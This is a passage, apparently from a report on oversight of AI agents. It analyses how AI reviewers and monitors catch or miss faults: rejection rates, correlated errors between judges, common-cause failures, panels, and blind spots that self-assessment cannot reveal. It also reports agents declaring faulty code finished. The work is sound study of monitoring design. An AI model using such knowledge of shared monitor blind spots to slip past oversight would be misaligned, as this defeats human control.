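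A dissenting AI can also make people less sure of themselves. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people predicted strangers' incomes with advice from three AI systems. Their average confidence rose from 3.90 to 4.41 when the advisers all agreed and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 when they disagreed. Lower confidence is useful when the majority is wrong but harmful when it is right.

### When one AI agent must oppose another

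AI agents fairly readily object when instructed to, which supports the second premise. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three AI models discuss 50 opinion questions and varied the tone of their instructions. Under friendly instructions, the models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71 to 96 per cent of replies, depending on the committee. Under hostile instructions, they did so in 10 to 19 per cent. Even then, two copies of the same model mostly softened their agreement instead of abandoning it. They reported leaning towards disagreement in 12 per cent of replies, compared with 44 per cent for pairs from different model families.

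By the end of the discussions, the models had kept their original answer in 92 to 97 per cent of comparisons. This may have been justified, since the questions had no correct answers. Still, a company that reads a transcript full of disagreement shouldn't assume that any model reconsidered its answer.

When a question has a correct answer, objections can push an agent towards it or away from it. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave difficult exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In 37 per cent of cases, a copy changed its answer merely because it had a chance to reconsider. Of the remaining answers, 29 per cent changed once the copy saw what the others had chosen. These changes included both corrections and new errors. Making the agents more resistant to their peers suppressed both kinds of change and produced no detectable gain in accuracy.

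*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) gives a more favourable account of the earlier research, concluding that debate between AI agents works best when each agent has to defend a fixed position and a separate evaluator decides the result. This way, no agent has to both oppose a decision and judge it fairly. But the evaluator still has to tell good objections from bad ones, which was the original problem. The paper also cites a 2025 study that attributed most of the benefit of AI debate to simple voting.

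### A stricter reviewer or a better one

If a company tells its payment reviewer to be more suspicious and the reviewer starts catching more forgeries, it may have become better at recognising them, or it may be rejecting more payments, including legitimate ones. Psychologists use signal detection theory to tell these two effects apart in this kind of judgement.

Imagine that the reviewer gives each payment a suspicion score and rejects any payment that scores above a threshold. Forged payments usually score higher than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. An instruction to object can lower the threshold. To discriminate better, the reviewer has to pull the two ranges apart, which takes better evidence or better judgement. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual measure of the distance between them:

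d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of sound work rejected)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer that catches 50 per cent of forgeries and rejects 7 per cent of sound payments has a d′ of about 1.5. If a new instruction makes it catch 93 per cent of forgeries and reject 50 per cent of sound payments, its d′ is still about 1.5. The instruction has made the reviewer reject more payments without improving its ability to tell forgeries from sound ones.

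*Youden's J* is a simpler measure, and it needs no bell curve:

J = share of faults caught − share of sound work rejected

The reviewer in this example has a J of 0.50 − 0.07 = 0.43 before the instruction and 0.93 − 0.50 = 0.43 after it. A perfect reviewer scores 1. A reviewer that rejects payments at random scores 0, and so does one that objects to every payment, because it catches all the forgeries but also rejects all the sound payments. J still depends somewhat on the threshold. With a threshold halfway between the ones used before and after the instruction, the same reviewer would catch 77 per cent of forgeries and reject 23 per cent of sound payments, for a J of 0.54. A company can therefore gain something by adjusting the threshold of a reviewer that is far too lenient, even if the reviewer's judgement never improves.

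Language models seem to behave much as the theory predicts. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested prompt changes meant to bias a model's answers in one direction. The threshold moved reliably in all 14 comparisons where the model wasn't already giving nearly the same answer every time, while d′ moved reliably in only 3 of them. Those prompts didn't order a model to play devil's advocate, so this is indirect evidence against the third premise. It is still a good reason for a company to measure both shares before it credits a new instruction with better reviews.

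Requiring a reviewer to propose a fix gives it a reason to find a fault, and in code review this can lead it to reject correct programs. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), AI reviewers judged whether programs met their requirements. On average, they wrongly rejected 42 per cent of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 61 per cent when also asked for an explanation and a fix. Some of those programs may have had real defects, since the tests that certified them could be incomplete. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) repeated the comparison on audited programs, and the fuller prompt raised false rejections by only 5.4 percentage points.

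Giving a reviewer more material to read can also lead it to reject more correct work, if it treats anything it can't verify as suspect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that a longer record of an agent's steps gives an AI overseer more claims to verify.

### Ten models reviewing finished code

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) of Amazon tested how well AI agents review work that another agent has declared finished. They first built 280 chains of 20 programming requests each from the histories of 140 open-source projects. An agent handled each request in a fresh conversation, building on the code left by the previous requests. The researchers checked each submission with hidden tests based on the developers' own, and did not tell the agent the result. Ten models working this way completed an average of 51 per cent of the chains.

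For the review experiment, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong submissions from each of ten models and paired each one with a correct solution that the same model had written for the same request on another attempt. Each model then reviewed all 2,180 programs. Since an agent had submitted every wrong program as finished, the experiment measures how often a reviewer catches faults that the acting agent missed, which is what matters most about a second reviewer.

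| Reviewer | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

Seven of the models were lenient and accepted between 77 and 95 per cent of the wrong programs. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected between 41 and 58 per cent of the correct ones. No model had a J above 0.15. GPT-6 Astra caught far more faults than Claude Opus 4.8, but it rejected correct programs almost as often as wrong ones. If an instruction to object only made a reviewer like Opus 4.8 behave like GPT-6 Astra, the company would get many more objections, but they would be almost no help in distinguishing wrong programs from correct ones.

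The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests, and nearly always did. They couldn't see the hidden tests, and they didn't know who had written the program. One chain shows why the tests mattered. One request was for three labels that programmers could attach to a function to turn it into a command, each of which had to work alone. The next was to make the labels work together. GPT-5.6 did so, but two of the labels then stopped working alone. The code passed all 41 application tests the model could see, so the model declared the work complete. The new request hadn't mentioned using a label alone, so a reviewer with only that request and the code could easily have approved the change too.

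This limits what the experiment proves. A reviewer with the earlier requests, the users' own tests or someone to ask would probably do better, so the low scores don't show the most these models can recognise. But missing information can't fully explain the scores, because for every wrong program the same author had written a correct one on another attempt. Many companies would also give a reviewer agent only the request and the finished work. A payment reviewer that can have someone phone the supplier is in a much better position.

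Cuadron and Gupta also tested objections based on actual test failures. Whenever hidden tests failed after a request, the agent received a message that outside verification had failed and got one chance to repair the code. The average share of chains completed rose from 51 to 59 per cent, with individual models gaining between 1 and 22 points. Naming the failing tests worked much better than repeating the bare message. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5 per cent of its failures in one round when the message named the tests, compared with 16.8 per cent after one round of the bare message and 28.8 per cent after four.

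Even these accurate objections sometimes led agents to break working code while repairing a fault. The share of chains in which this happened rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

### When corrections do more harm than good

If an objection sends a decision back for revision, the fourth premise becomes a matter of arithmetic. Dastidar gives the condition under which review improves the results:

(1 − p) · c · r > p · f · b

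- *p* is the share of the acting agent's decisions that are sound before review.
- *c* is the share of faulty decisions that the reviewer flags.
- *r* is the share of those flagged faults that the revision repairs.
- *f* is the share of sound decisions that the reviewer flags by mistake.
- *b* is the share of those mistaken flags that lead the agent to spoil a sound decision.

The left side is the share of all decisions that review repairs, and the right side is the share it spoils. Take an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time and a reviewer told to be tough, with c = 0.5, r = 0.7, f = 0.2 and b = 0.1:

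0.05 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.0175

0.95 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.019

Out of 10,000 decisions, 500 are faulty. The reviewer flags 250 of them, and the agent repairs 175. But the reviewer also flags 1,900 of the 9,500 sound decisions, and the agent spoils 190 of those. After 2,150 revisions, the company has 15 more faulty decisions than it started with, even though the reviewer catches half of all faults and nine in ten of its mistaken objections do no harm.

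The balance gets worse as the acting agent improves. If the agent were right 99 per cent of the time and nothing else changed, review would repair 35 decisions and spoil 198. A company that required objections when its agent was weak should repeat the calculation after every upgrade. The condition also counts every decision equally. If each repair prevents a 400,000-pound fraud and each spoiled decision costs a late fee, the company should accept the 15 extra errors in the earlier calculation.

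Few organisations have measured these quantities. Dastidar estimates c at about 0.20 and r at about 0.75 for Leni's spreadsheet checks. Review alone added only 1.5 percentage points to the system's score, but Dastidar saw no false alarm spoil a correct result.

Cuadron and Gupta measured b, the share of false alarms after which the agent broke working code, by sending false alarms at random after correct submissions. The share was 1.4 to 1.7 per cent when the agent could continue the conversation in which it had written the code. When it had to start afresh, the share was 3.5 to 11.4 per cent in the completed runs.

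Their figures allow a rough estimate of what a strict reviewer would do. Suppose GPT-6 Astra reviewed 10,000 submissions at its average rates, 5 per cent of them were wrong, and each rejection told the acting agent only that verification had failed. As the acting agent, GPT-6.1, starting each repair in a fresh conversation, would fix about 38 wrong programs and break about 233 correct ones. GPT-5.6, continuing its original conversation, would fix about 89 and break about 78. In both cases the reviewer would raise more than 5,000 false alarms, which neither result would justify.

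A company can avoid most of this damage by keeping b close to zero. If the payment reviewer must give a reason for any objection, someone can check that reason before anyone edits the payment. Resolving a mistaken objection would then take one phone call to the supplier.

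## When a second reviewer adds a second opinion

Suppose the purchasing agent misses one in ten forged payment requests, and the company adds a reviewer agent that also misses one in ten when tested alone. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one forgery in a hundred gets past both. If they miss exactly the same forgeries, one in ten still gets through. A company that knows only the two miss rates can't tell how many forgeries will get past both agents.

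### The chance that both miss

Call the acting agent's miss rate p₁ and the reviewer's p₂, and score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. Both miss a forgery exactly when the product of their scores is 1, so the chance of a joint miss is the average of that product. The *covariance* of two scores is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is the chance of a joint miss minus p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a score that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Rearranging these definitions gives the formula used by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*:

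P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues call the result *false agreement* because both parties accept the same false claim. When both miss rates are 0.10, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| ρ | Forgeries that both miss | Share of the acting agent's misses that the reviewer catches |
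|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.44 | about 5% | about half |
| 1 | 10% | none |

When both reviewers have the same miss rate p, the last column is (1 − p)(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their misses. This is the "catch" factor in the chain from reach to effect, and a correlation of 0.44 nearly halves it.

That value is realistic. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran AI judges on 560 dangerous agent actions. Two judges that each missed 10.5 per cent of the actions both missed the same 5.2 per cent, which implies a ρ of about 0.43. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same 1.1 per cent.

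The joint miss rate can't exceed the lower of the two reviewers' miss rates, because any fault that both reviewers miss is one the better reviewer missed. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of miss rates of 10 and 5 per cent. The joint miss rate would be 0.5 per cent if the mistakes were independent and 5 per cent if they overlapped completely, a tenfold difference with no change in either reviewer's accuracy.

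When the acting agent and the reviewer have different miss rates, the correlation between their misses, ρ, cannot reach 1. If the agent misses 5 per cent of forgeries and the reviewer misses 10 per cent, the maximum is about 0.69. At that value, the reviewer catches nothing the agent missed, although a correlation below 1 might suggest that it catches some. For this reason, both Gorbett and colleagues and Yang also report correlation as a share of its highest possible value.

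A less correlated reviewer can still be a worse choice. Suppose the company's current reviewer misses 10 per cent of forgeries and has a ρ of 0.4 with the acting agent. The company replaces it with one from another developer that has a ρ of 0.3 but misses 20 per cent. The joint miss rate rises from 4.6 to 5.6 per cent because the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in independence.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

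The company might add more reviewers and let them vote. Suppose there are n of them, each with miss rate p, and every pair has correlation ρ. Write v for p(1−p), the variance of one reviewer's score. The variance of the total score is n variances plus n(n−1) covariances, or nv + n(n−1)ρv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average score:

(v/n) × [1 + (n−1)ρ]

For fully independent reviewers the variance would be v divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the *effective number of reviewers*:

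n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

Survey researchers make the same correction when they interview several people from one village, because their answers tend to be alike. As the number of reviewers n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With a ρ of 0.44, two reviewers count as 1.4 independent ones, nine count as 2.0, and an unlimited number would count as 2.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured 2.18 for a real panel of nine AI judges, and *SynthAVE* (2026) reports about 2.6 for a panel of 21.

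The effective number describes how much a panel's *average* vote varies, so it suits a company that counts votes. If any one reviewer can veto a payment, a forgery gets through only when all of them miss it. For that case, Yang calculates how many independent layers of checking would produce the same joint miss rate:

n_mult = ln P(all miss) / ln p

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and p is the geometric mean of the miss rates if they differ. Two reviewers with miss rates of 0.10 and a ρ of 0.44 are worth 1.3 layers by this measure. Yang's pairs of AI judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.4. An AI judge paired with a fixed set of text-matching rules was worth about 1.9 to 2.1, close to full independence, though the same rules missed 53 per cent of dangerous actions in cloud computing, a field they weren't written for. (These figures count a referral to a person as a miss.)

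Letting any reviewer veto a payment also increases false alarms. If each of nine reviewers wrongly rejects 2 per cent of sound payments and their false alarms are independent, together they will block about 17 per cent of sound payments. Ideally, the company's reviewers would miss different forgeries but raise the same false alarms, though there is no guarantee that they will.

### Shared components

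Engineers met the same problem with backup equipment. Two pumps on the same power supply don't protect a plant from a power cut. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure* and usually measure it with the *beta factor*, the share of one component's failures whose cause also disables its partner. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), Fleming's beta factor is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems.

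Ghanem and Al-Bander apply it to AI reviewers. With probability γ, something the acting agent and reviewer share makes both miss a fault. The rest of the time, each misses it independently with probability q:

p = γ + (1−γ)q

P(both miss) = γ + (1−γ)q²

β = γ/p

If p is 0.10 and ρ is 0.44, then γ is about 0.046, q about 0.056 and β about 0.46. Out of 1,000 forgeries, about 46 get past both agents for a shared reason, such as a connector that drops the second page of every email. Each agent independently misses another 54, and about 3 of those are forgeries that the other agent also happens to miss.

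Suppose the company adds more reviewers that use the same connector. With k parties in all, the chance that all of them miss a forgery is γ + (1−γ)qᵏ. As k grows, the second term soon becomes negligible but γ stays the same, so a hundred reviewers would still let through 46 forgeries in 1,000. A single reviewer whose mistakes were entirely unrelated to the acting agent's would cut the number to 10. None of the setups that Ghanem and Al-Bander modelled achieves that independence on faults that an ordinary program can't settle.

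A beta factor of 0.46 is high by engineering standards. The range in IEC 61508 for programmable electronics of deliberately different designs is roughly 0.005 to 0.05. Ghanem and Al-Bander got their figure by working backwards from Kohli's panel. Because the panel's members judged text rather than auditing an agent, the figure is only a rough guide to the beta factor of a payment reviewer.

### Faults that are hard for everyone

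Replacing every shared component wouldn't bring ρ to zero. Software engineers learned this from *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program and a voting system compares the outputs. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

In *An experimental evaluation of the assumption of independence in multiversion programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran them on a million test cases. The individual versions were very reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

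Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation the year before, in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software subject to coincident errors* (1985). They gave each input x a difficulty θ(x), the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Even if two teams never meet, both are more likely to fail where θ is high. The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which is always the square of the average plus the variance:

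P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

Joint failures therefore exceed the independent prediction whenever some inputs are harder than others.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 forgeries are very good and each reviewer misses 70 per cent of them. The other 900 are clumsy, and each reviewer misses one in thirty. Each reviewer then misses 70 good forgeries and 30 clumsy ones, or 10 per cent overall. Two reviewers with no shared component will both miss about 49 of the good ones and 1 of the clumsy ones, or 5 per cent overall, which again gives a ρ of 0.44.

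In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller let the two versions come from different development methods, each with its own difficulty function. The extra term is then the covariance of the two functions, which can be negative. If the forgeries that are hard for one method to catch are easy for the other, the pair does better than independent reviewers would. The company could aim for this by pairing an agent that reads the email with a program that checks when the bank details last changed. A well-written forgery is hard for the agent to catch, but no harder than any other forgery for the program.

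The same reasoning applies to running one reviewer several times. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models each wrong answer as having its own probability of being accepted. Another run helps catch a wrong answer that the reviewer accepts half the time, but hardly helps with one it accepts almost every time. The paper cites earlier evidence that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect. Upgrading the acting agent could therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the share that the reviewer accepts almost every time.

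If shared components cause most of the joint misses, a reviewer built on a different model should help. If the forgeries are hard to recognise from the email, both agents need better evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier. Yang tried to separate the two causes by using other judges' misses to measure how difficult each case was. Difficulty accounted for 32 to 62 per cent of the excess joint misses, depending on which judges were used and what counted as a miss. That range is too wide for a company to decide which remedy to spend money on.

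### What pairs of reviewers can't reveal

The two examples above have the same miss rate and nearly the same correlation, but they lead to different advice about adding reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit Toeda with this objection to their argument that a panel with shared components can't reduce misses below a fixed floor.

Toeda's alternative model puts no floor on the chance that everyone misses a fault. Each fault has its own chance h of getting past a reviewer, h varies smoothly between 0 and 1 across faults, and reviewers otherwise err independently. The chance that everyone misses is given below, with the spread of h chosen to match the shared-cause model for one and two parties.

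| Parties judging each fault | Fixed floor of shared misses | Smooth spread of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The third through ninth reviewers add almost nothing if the floor is real, but they remove about four-fifths of the remaining joint misses if difficulty is spread smoothly. The effective number of reviewers for a panel of nine is two in both cases, because it depends only on n and ρ. A company that looked only at that figure could dismiss a panel that was working well.

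Pairwise data can't determine the size of the floor. If h is the chance of missing a given fault, the chance that k parties all miss is the average of hᵏ, so single miss rates give the average of h and pairs give the average of h². Many different spreads of h share both averages, including mixtures with a small floor and a range of difficulty above it. Telling them apart requires at least the average of h³, which can be measured only if three parties judge the same faults. Until someone does that, 4.6 per cent is only the largest floor consistent with the data, and the true floor could be zero.

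The same ambiguity affects large machines. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several failure models for a 30-component system, all set to the same pairwise beta factor. Under the most stressful settings, the average number of components lost in the first failure ranged from 1.9 to 15 across the models.

Counting the faults that everybody misses still won't identify the cause. *CO · FAILURE* describes 67 models that all seemed to fail the same 16 questions on a mathematics benchmark, after the researchers had excluded one for a technical reason. The researchers read the questions and found that all 16 failures were grading errors, because the reference answers were in a form, such as "864 inches²", that no response could match. A company whose reviewers all seem to miss the same fraudulent payment should likewise check that the payment really was fraudulent.

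### Two matching counts of satellites

Two checks can look very different and still share the one component that matters. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) documents such a case. Rovai built software to compare two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit, CelesTrak and GCAT, and count seven kinds of discrepancy. The software computed each count twice, once with a Python program that worked from the source files and once with database queries over a network of 2.3 million facts built from those files. If any pair of counts differed, the software would stop with an error.

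All seven pairs matched, and Rovai published the results, but three of the counts were wrong. In the worst case, Rovai reported that the catalogues disagreed about whether 932 objects were still in orbit. Rovai now treats 220 as the correct figure.

Both paths had imported the same list of GCAT status codes that meant an object was gone, and both treated every other code as "still in orbit". But many codes record only how one phase of a flight ended. GCAT's record for the Gemini 8 spacecraft ends with its docking with another vehicle, while CelesTrak records its landing. Both records are correct, but the software counted them as a disagreement. Docking, transfer and similar codes accounted for 640 of the 932 supposed disagreements.

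The other two errors had different causes. Rovai's software had never downloaded one of GCAT's files, and it had missed ten objects that CelesTrak did mark as lost to tracking. Comparing the two computations couldn't reveal these mistakes either, because both started from the same incomplete reading of the sources.

Rovai corrected the count to 261 after reading GCAT's documentation, but the new count was also wrong. The new rule treated every explosion or collision as the end of an object, although GCAT often lists a later phase in which the object is still in orbit. That mistake produced 42 false disagreements. Rovai had written three new checks in response to the first error, but none of them flagged the second. One check grouped the false disagreements in a table, which Rovai read as confirmation that the correction was right.

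Asking an AI reviewer for an independent interpretation isn't enough to get one, at least when the model can see the work it is supposed to check. Rovai asked three models, without access to tools, to write an independent second program for the faulty count. Of the 75 programs they produced, 72 computed the same wrong number. In 30 of the attempts, the prompt included GCAT's own definitions of the codes, and 29 of those programs still repeated the error. The test covered one pipeline and one family of mistakes, so it can't show how often such checks fail.

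The payment reviewer can fail in the same way. Suppose the supplier database marks an account "verified" when a clerk has only typed it in twice. If both agents think this means someone phoned the supplier, they will agree about every forged account with that mark, even if different developers trained them.

### Why a reviewer can't find its own blind spots

The company could ask the reviewer which forgeries it is likely to miss, but *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a limit on what any such answer can reveal.

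Mahran describes an agent that works in two steps. It turns each input into a *percept*, which is whatever the agent registers of that input, and then computes its output from the percept. The central assumption is that the input affects the output only through the percept. The agent therefore can't tell apart two inputs that produce the same percept, and it must give the same output for both. That output includes any statement about the agent's own reliability, so no self-report can indicate that the two inputs differ.

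A forged email's sender address might replace one Latin letter with a Cyrillic letter that looks identical. If the reviewer's software converts both letters to the same character, the reviewer will treat the real and forged addresses alike. The reviewer might warn that addresses can be forged, but it would give the same warning about the real address.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The agent carries no memory from one input to the next. Any random numbers it uses count as part of the input.
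- It sees the two inputs separately. Showing it both addresses side by side creates a third input, which it may handle differently.
- The system stays the same. A reviewer with a new tool for inspecting characters is a different system, with different groups.
- Two inputs are either distinguishable or not. Real neural networks can separate inputs weakly, a case that Mahran leaves open.

The theorem follows almost immediately from its main assumption, so it isn't evidence of how many blind spots real reviewers have. In practice, it rules out self-assessment as a way to find blind spots in which an agent treats two different inputs as the same. The agent can learn of such a blind spot only from another that can tell the inputs apart, such as a program that compares the addresses character by character. A reviewer that can tell them apart may still judge them incorrectly, for example by noticing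 the odd letter but approving the payment anyway.

Mahran also proves that an extra monitor adds to what a group can distinguish only if it separates at least one pair of inputs that every existing member confuses. In Yang's data, a monitor's accuracy alone is a poor predictor of whether it adds anything. Adding rules about cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, but a panel of three AI judges had also caught all the extra actions those rules caught. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86 per cent of the dangerous actions when used alone, yet it caught two or three that each panel had missed.

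### Escalating only when reviewers disagree

People's time is expensive, so a company may have two agents judge every payment and send a person only those on which they disagree. The share of the more accurate agent's misses that this exposes, in Gorbett and colleagues' formula, is:

C = 1 − P(both miss) / min(p₁, p₂)

With miss rates of 10 per cent and a ρ of 0.44, C is about one half. Out of 1,000 forgeries, both agents reject about 850, both accept about 50, and they disagree on about 100, which go to the investigator. Even if the investigator never makes a mistake, the company still pays the 50 that both agents accepted.

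Managers can also misread the number of escalations. At these miss rates, independent agents would disagree on 180 of every 1,000 forgeries, while agents that miss the same forgeries would never disagree. If escalations fall after a software update, the agents may have become more accurate, or they may have started making the same mistakes.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated when it helps to check disagreements first. In their model, nine agents vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is normally wrong 20 per cent of the time, but in 10 per cent of cases shared bad evidence misleads them all and their error rate rises sharply. A verifier that is wrong 2 per cent of the time can check about a quarter of the votes, and its answer replaces the majority's. The table gives the final error rate under different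 ways of choosing which votes to check.

| Agents' error rate on bad evidence | No checks | Close votes only | Random votes | Votes where a check helps most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

When bad evidence misleads the agents 80 per cent of the time, close votes are the right ones to check. At 90 per cent, checking them is worse than choosing at random, and the best policy starts with the *unanimous* votes. All nine agents are wrong together in 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent, of the cases with bad evidence, which is 3.9 per cent of all cases. They are all right in 0.8⁹, or 13 per cent, of the ordinary cases, which is 12.1 per cent of all cases. About one unanimous verdict in four is therefore wrong:

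3.9 / (3.9 + 12.1) ≈ 0.24

The best policy requires error rates that a real company wouldn't know in advance. To estimate them, it would have to investigate a sample of payments that all its agents had approved.

Auditing a random sample is useful for measuring how often reviewers miss the same errors, but it is an inefficient way to stop those errors. In simulations, *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found that perfect audits of a random 40 per cent of items lowered the error floor only from 25 to 22 per cent, because most of the audits went to items the verifier already judged well. Using four verifiers with unrelated blind spots, any of which could reject an item, lowered it to 14 per cent. This approach requires four calls per item, and a company would first have to find four verifiers whose blind spots are actually unrelated.

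Gorbett and colleagues propose a test that can expose some shared errors without anyone knowing the right answers. Each agent judges a claim and its opposite separately, for instance that an account belongs to the supplier and that it belongs to someone else. If both agents accept both claims, both must have made a mistake. But two agents will pass the test if they both accept a forged account as the supplier's and reject the opposite claim, because those answers are consistent.

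## What experiments show about reviewers with shared training

In experiments, using a different model as the reviewer, rather than a second copy of the agent's model, removes much of the overlap in mistakes. Whether the reviewer comes from another developer matters much less. These results only partly support the usual advice to buy a purchasing agent's payment reviewer from a rival developer, on the grounds that models with different training should make different mistakes. A weak outside reviewer can also be worse than a strong one from the same family as the agent.

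Few of these experiments involve an agent that makes payments. In most of them, models answer exam questions, judge ready-made claims or look for errors that researchers planted.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly using answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models' answers to 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

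On HELM, each question has three wrong options, so two models that both missed a question would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time if they were guessing. Real pairs matched 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, they matched 42 per cent of the time, against about 13 per cent by chance. One model from Google and one from the software company Writer, which a buyer going by brand names would have taken for independent reviewers, matched on more than 99 per cent of the questions they both missed. The researchers know of no public connection between them.

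The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. It therefore isn't an error correlation and can't go into the formula for joint misses. Gorbett and colleagues note that pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on 9.2 per cent of all HELM questions and 17.7 per cent of Hugging Face's. A payment reviewer can miss only by approving a bad payment, so two reviewers that both miss always give the same wrong answer.

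*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* directly measures how often models are wrong together. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Each model was wrong on 28 to 36 per cent of the items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item, but they were all wrong on 51. Because of this overlap, the panel was equivalent to only about 2.18 independent votes. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1 per cent of those answers were wrong.

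Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about. But even on the 179 items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly increased the overlap, lowering the figure for the full set to 1.94. An estimate that treats people as interchangeable suggests that a panel of ten people would be worth about 5.8 votes on the same items.

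Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge that grades work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training could explain this, but so could grading conventions that none of the judges had been given in writing, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

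Multiple-choice tests probably understate how often every model fails on the same question, because a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a group of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. At least one model got each question right with options, but all of them failed the same ten without. Five AI judges graded the written answers, so some of the ten may be grading mistakes, like the 16 maths failures in *CO · FAILURE*. For a reviewer, approving or rejecting payments is closer to the multiple-choice test, while working out what is wrong with a supplier's file is closer to the written one.

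### What another developer's model restores

Chen also measured how much the overlap shrinks as the second model becomes less closely related to the first. Fifteen models from nine families answered an easier mix of questions and a harder set. In a separate test, Chen drew repeated answers from a single model. The last column of the table applies the earlier formula to these correlations, assuming that the acting agent and the reviewer each miss one forgery in ten.

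| Reviewer | Error correlation | Share of the acting agent's misses it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same model | 0.80 | 18% |
| Different model, same family | 0.40 to 0.53 | 42% to 54% |
| Different family | 0.38 to 0.46 | 49% to 56% |

Most of the improvement comes from using a different model, even one from the same family. Choosing a model from another family adds only 2 to 6 percentage points on the same set of questions. The last column is an illustration, not a forecast, because these models answered questions rather than reviewing each other's work, and the 0.80 figure comes from one model.

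In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, but only two of the 36 pairs came from the same family, so this is weak evidence about families. The panel shows more clearly that using different families does not guarantee independence. The three most correlated pairs all crossed families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. The best judges also tended to fail on the same hard items. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, which implies that their average correlation had risen to about 0.44.

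Kim and colleagues found a similar effect of accuracy. They used a regression to estimate how much each feature adds to the rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | about +5 points | about +13.5 points |

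On HELM, accuracy matters about six times as much as a shared company, while on Hugging Face a shared company or architecture matters more. In a third test, in which 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, the company effect was too small to distinguish from chance. A buyer who takes the best model from each of two developers may therefore lose some of the independence expected from using different developers. This doesn't justify buying worse models, because they make more mistakes.

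Lower error correlation also reduces shared mistakes less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues gave the same true and false claims to 15 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained networks, from five families. They compared families using *probes*, small classifiers that predict whether a claim is true from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But false agreement, the share of false claims that both probes in a pair accepted, fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

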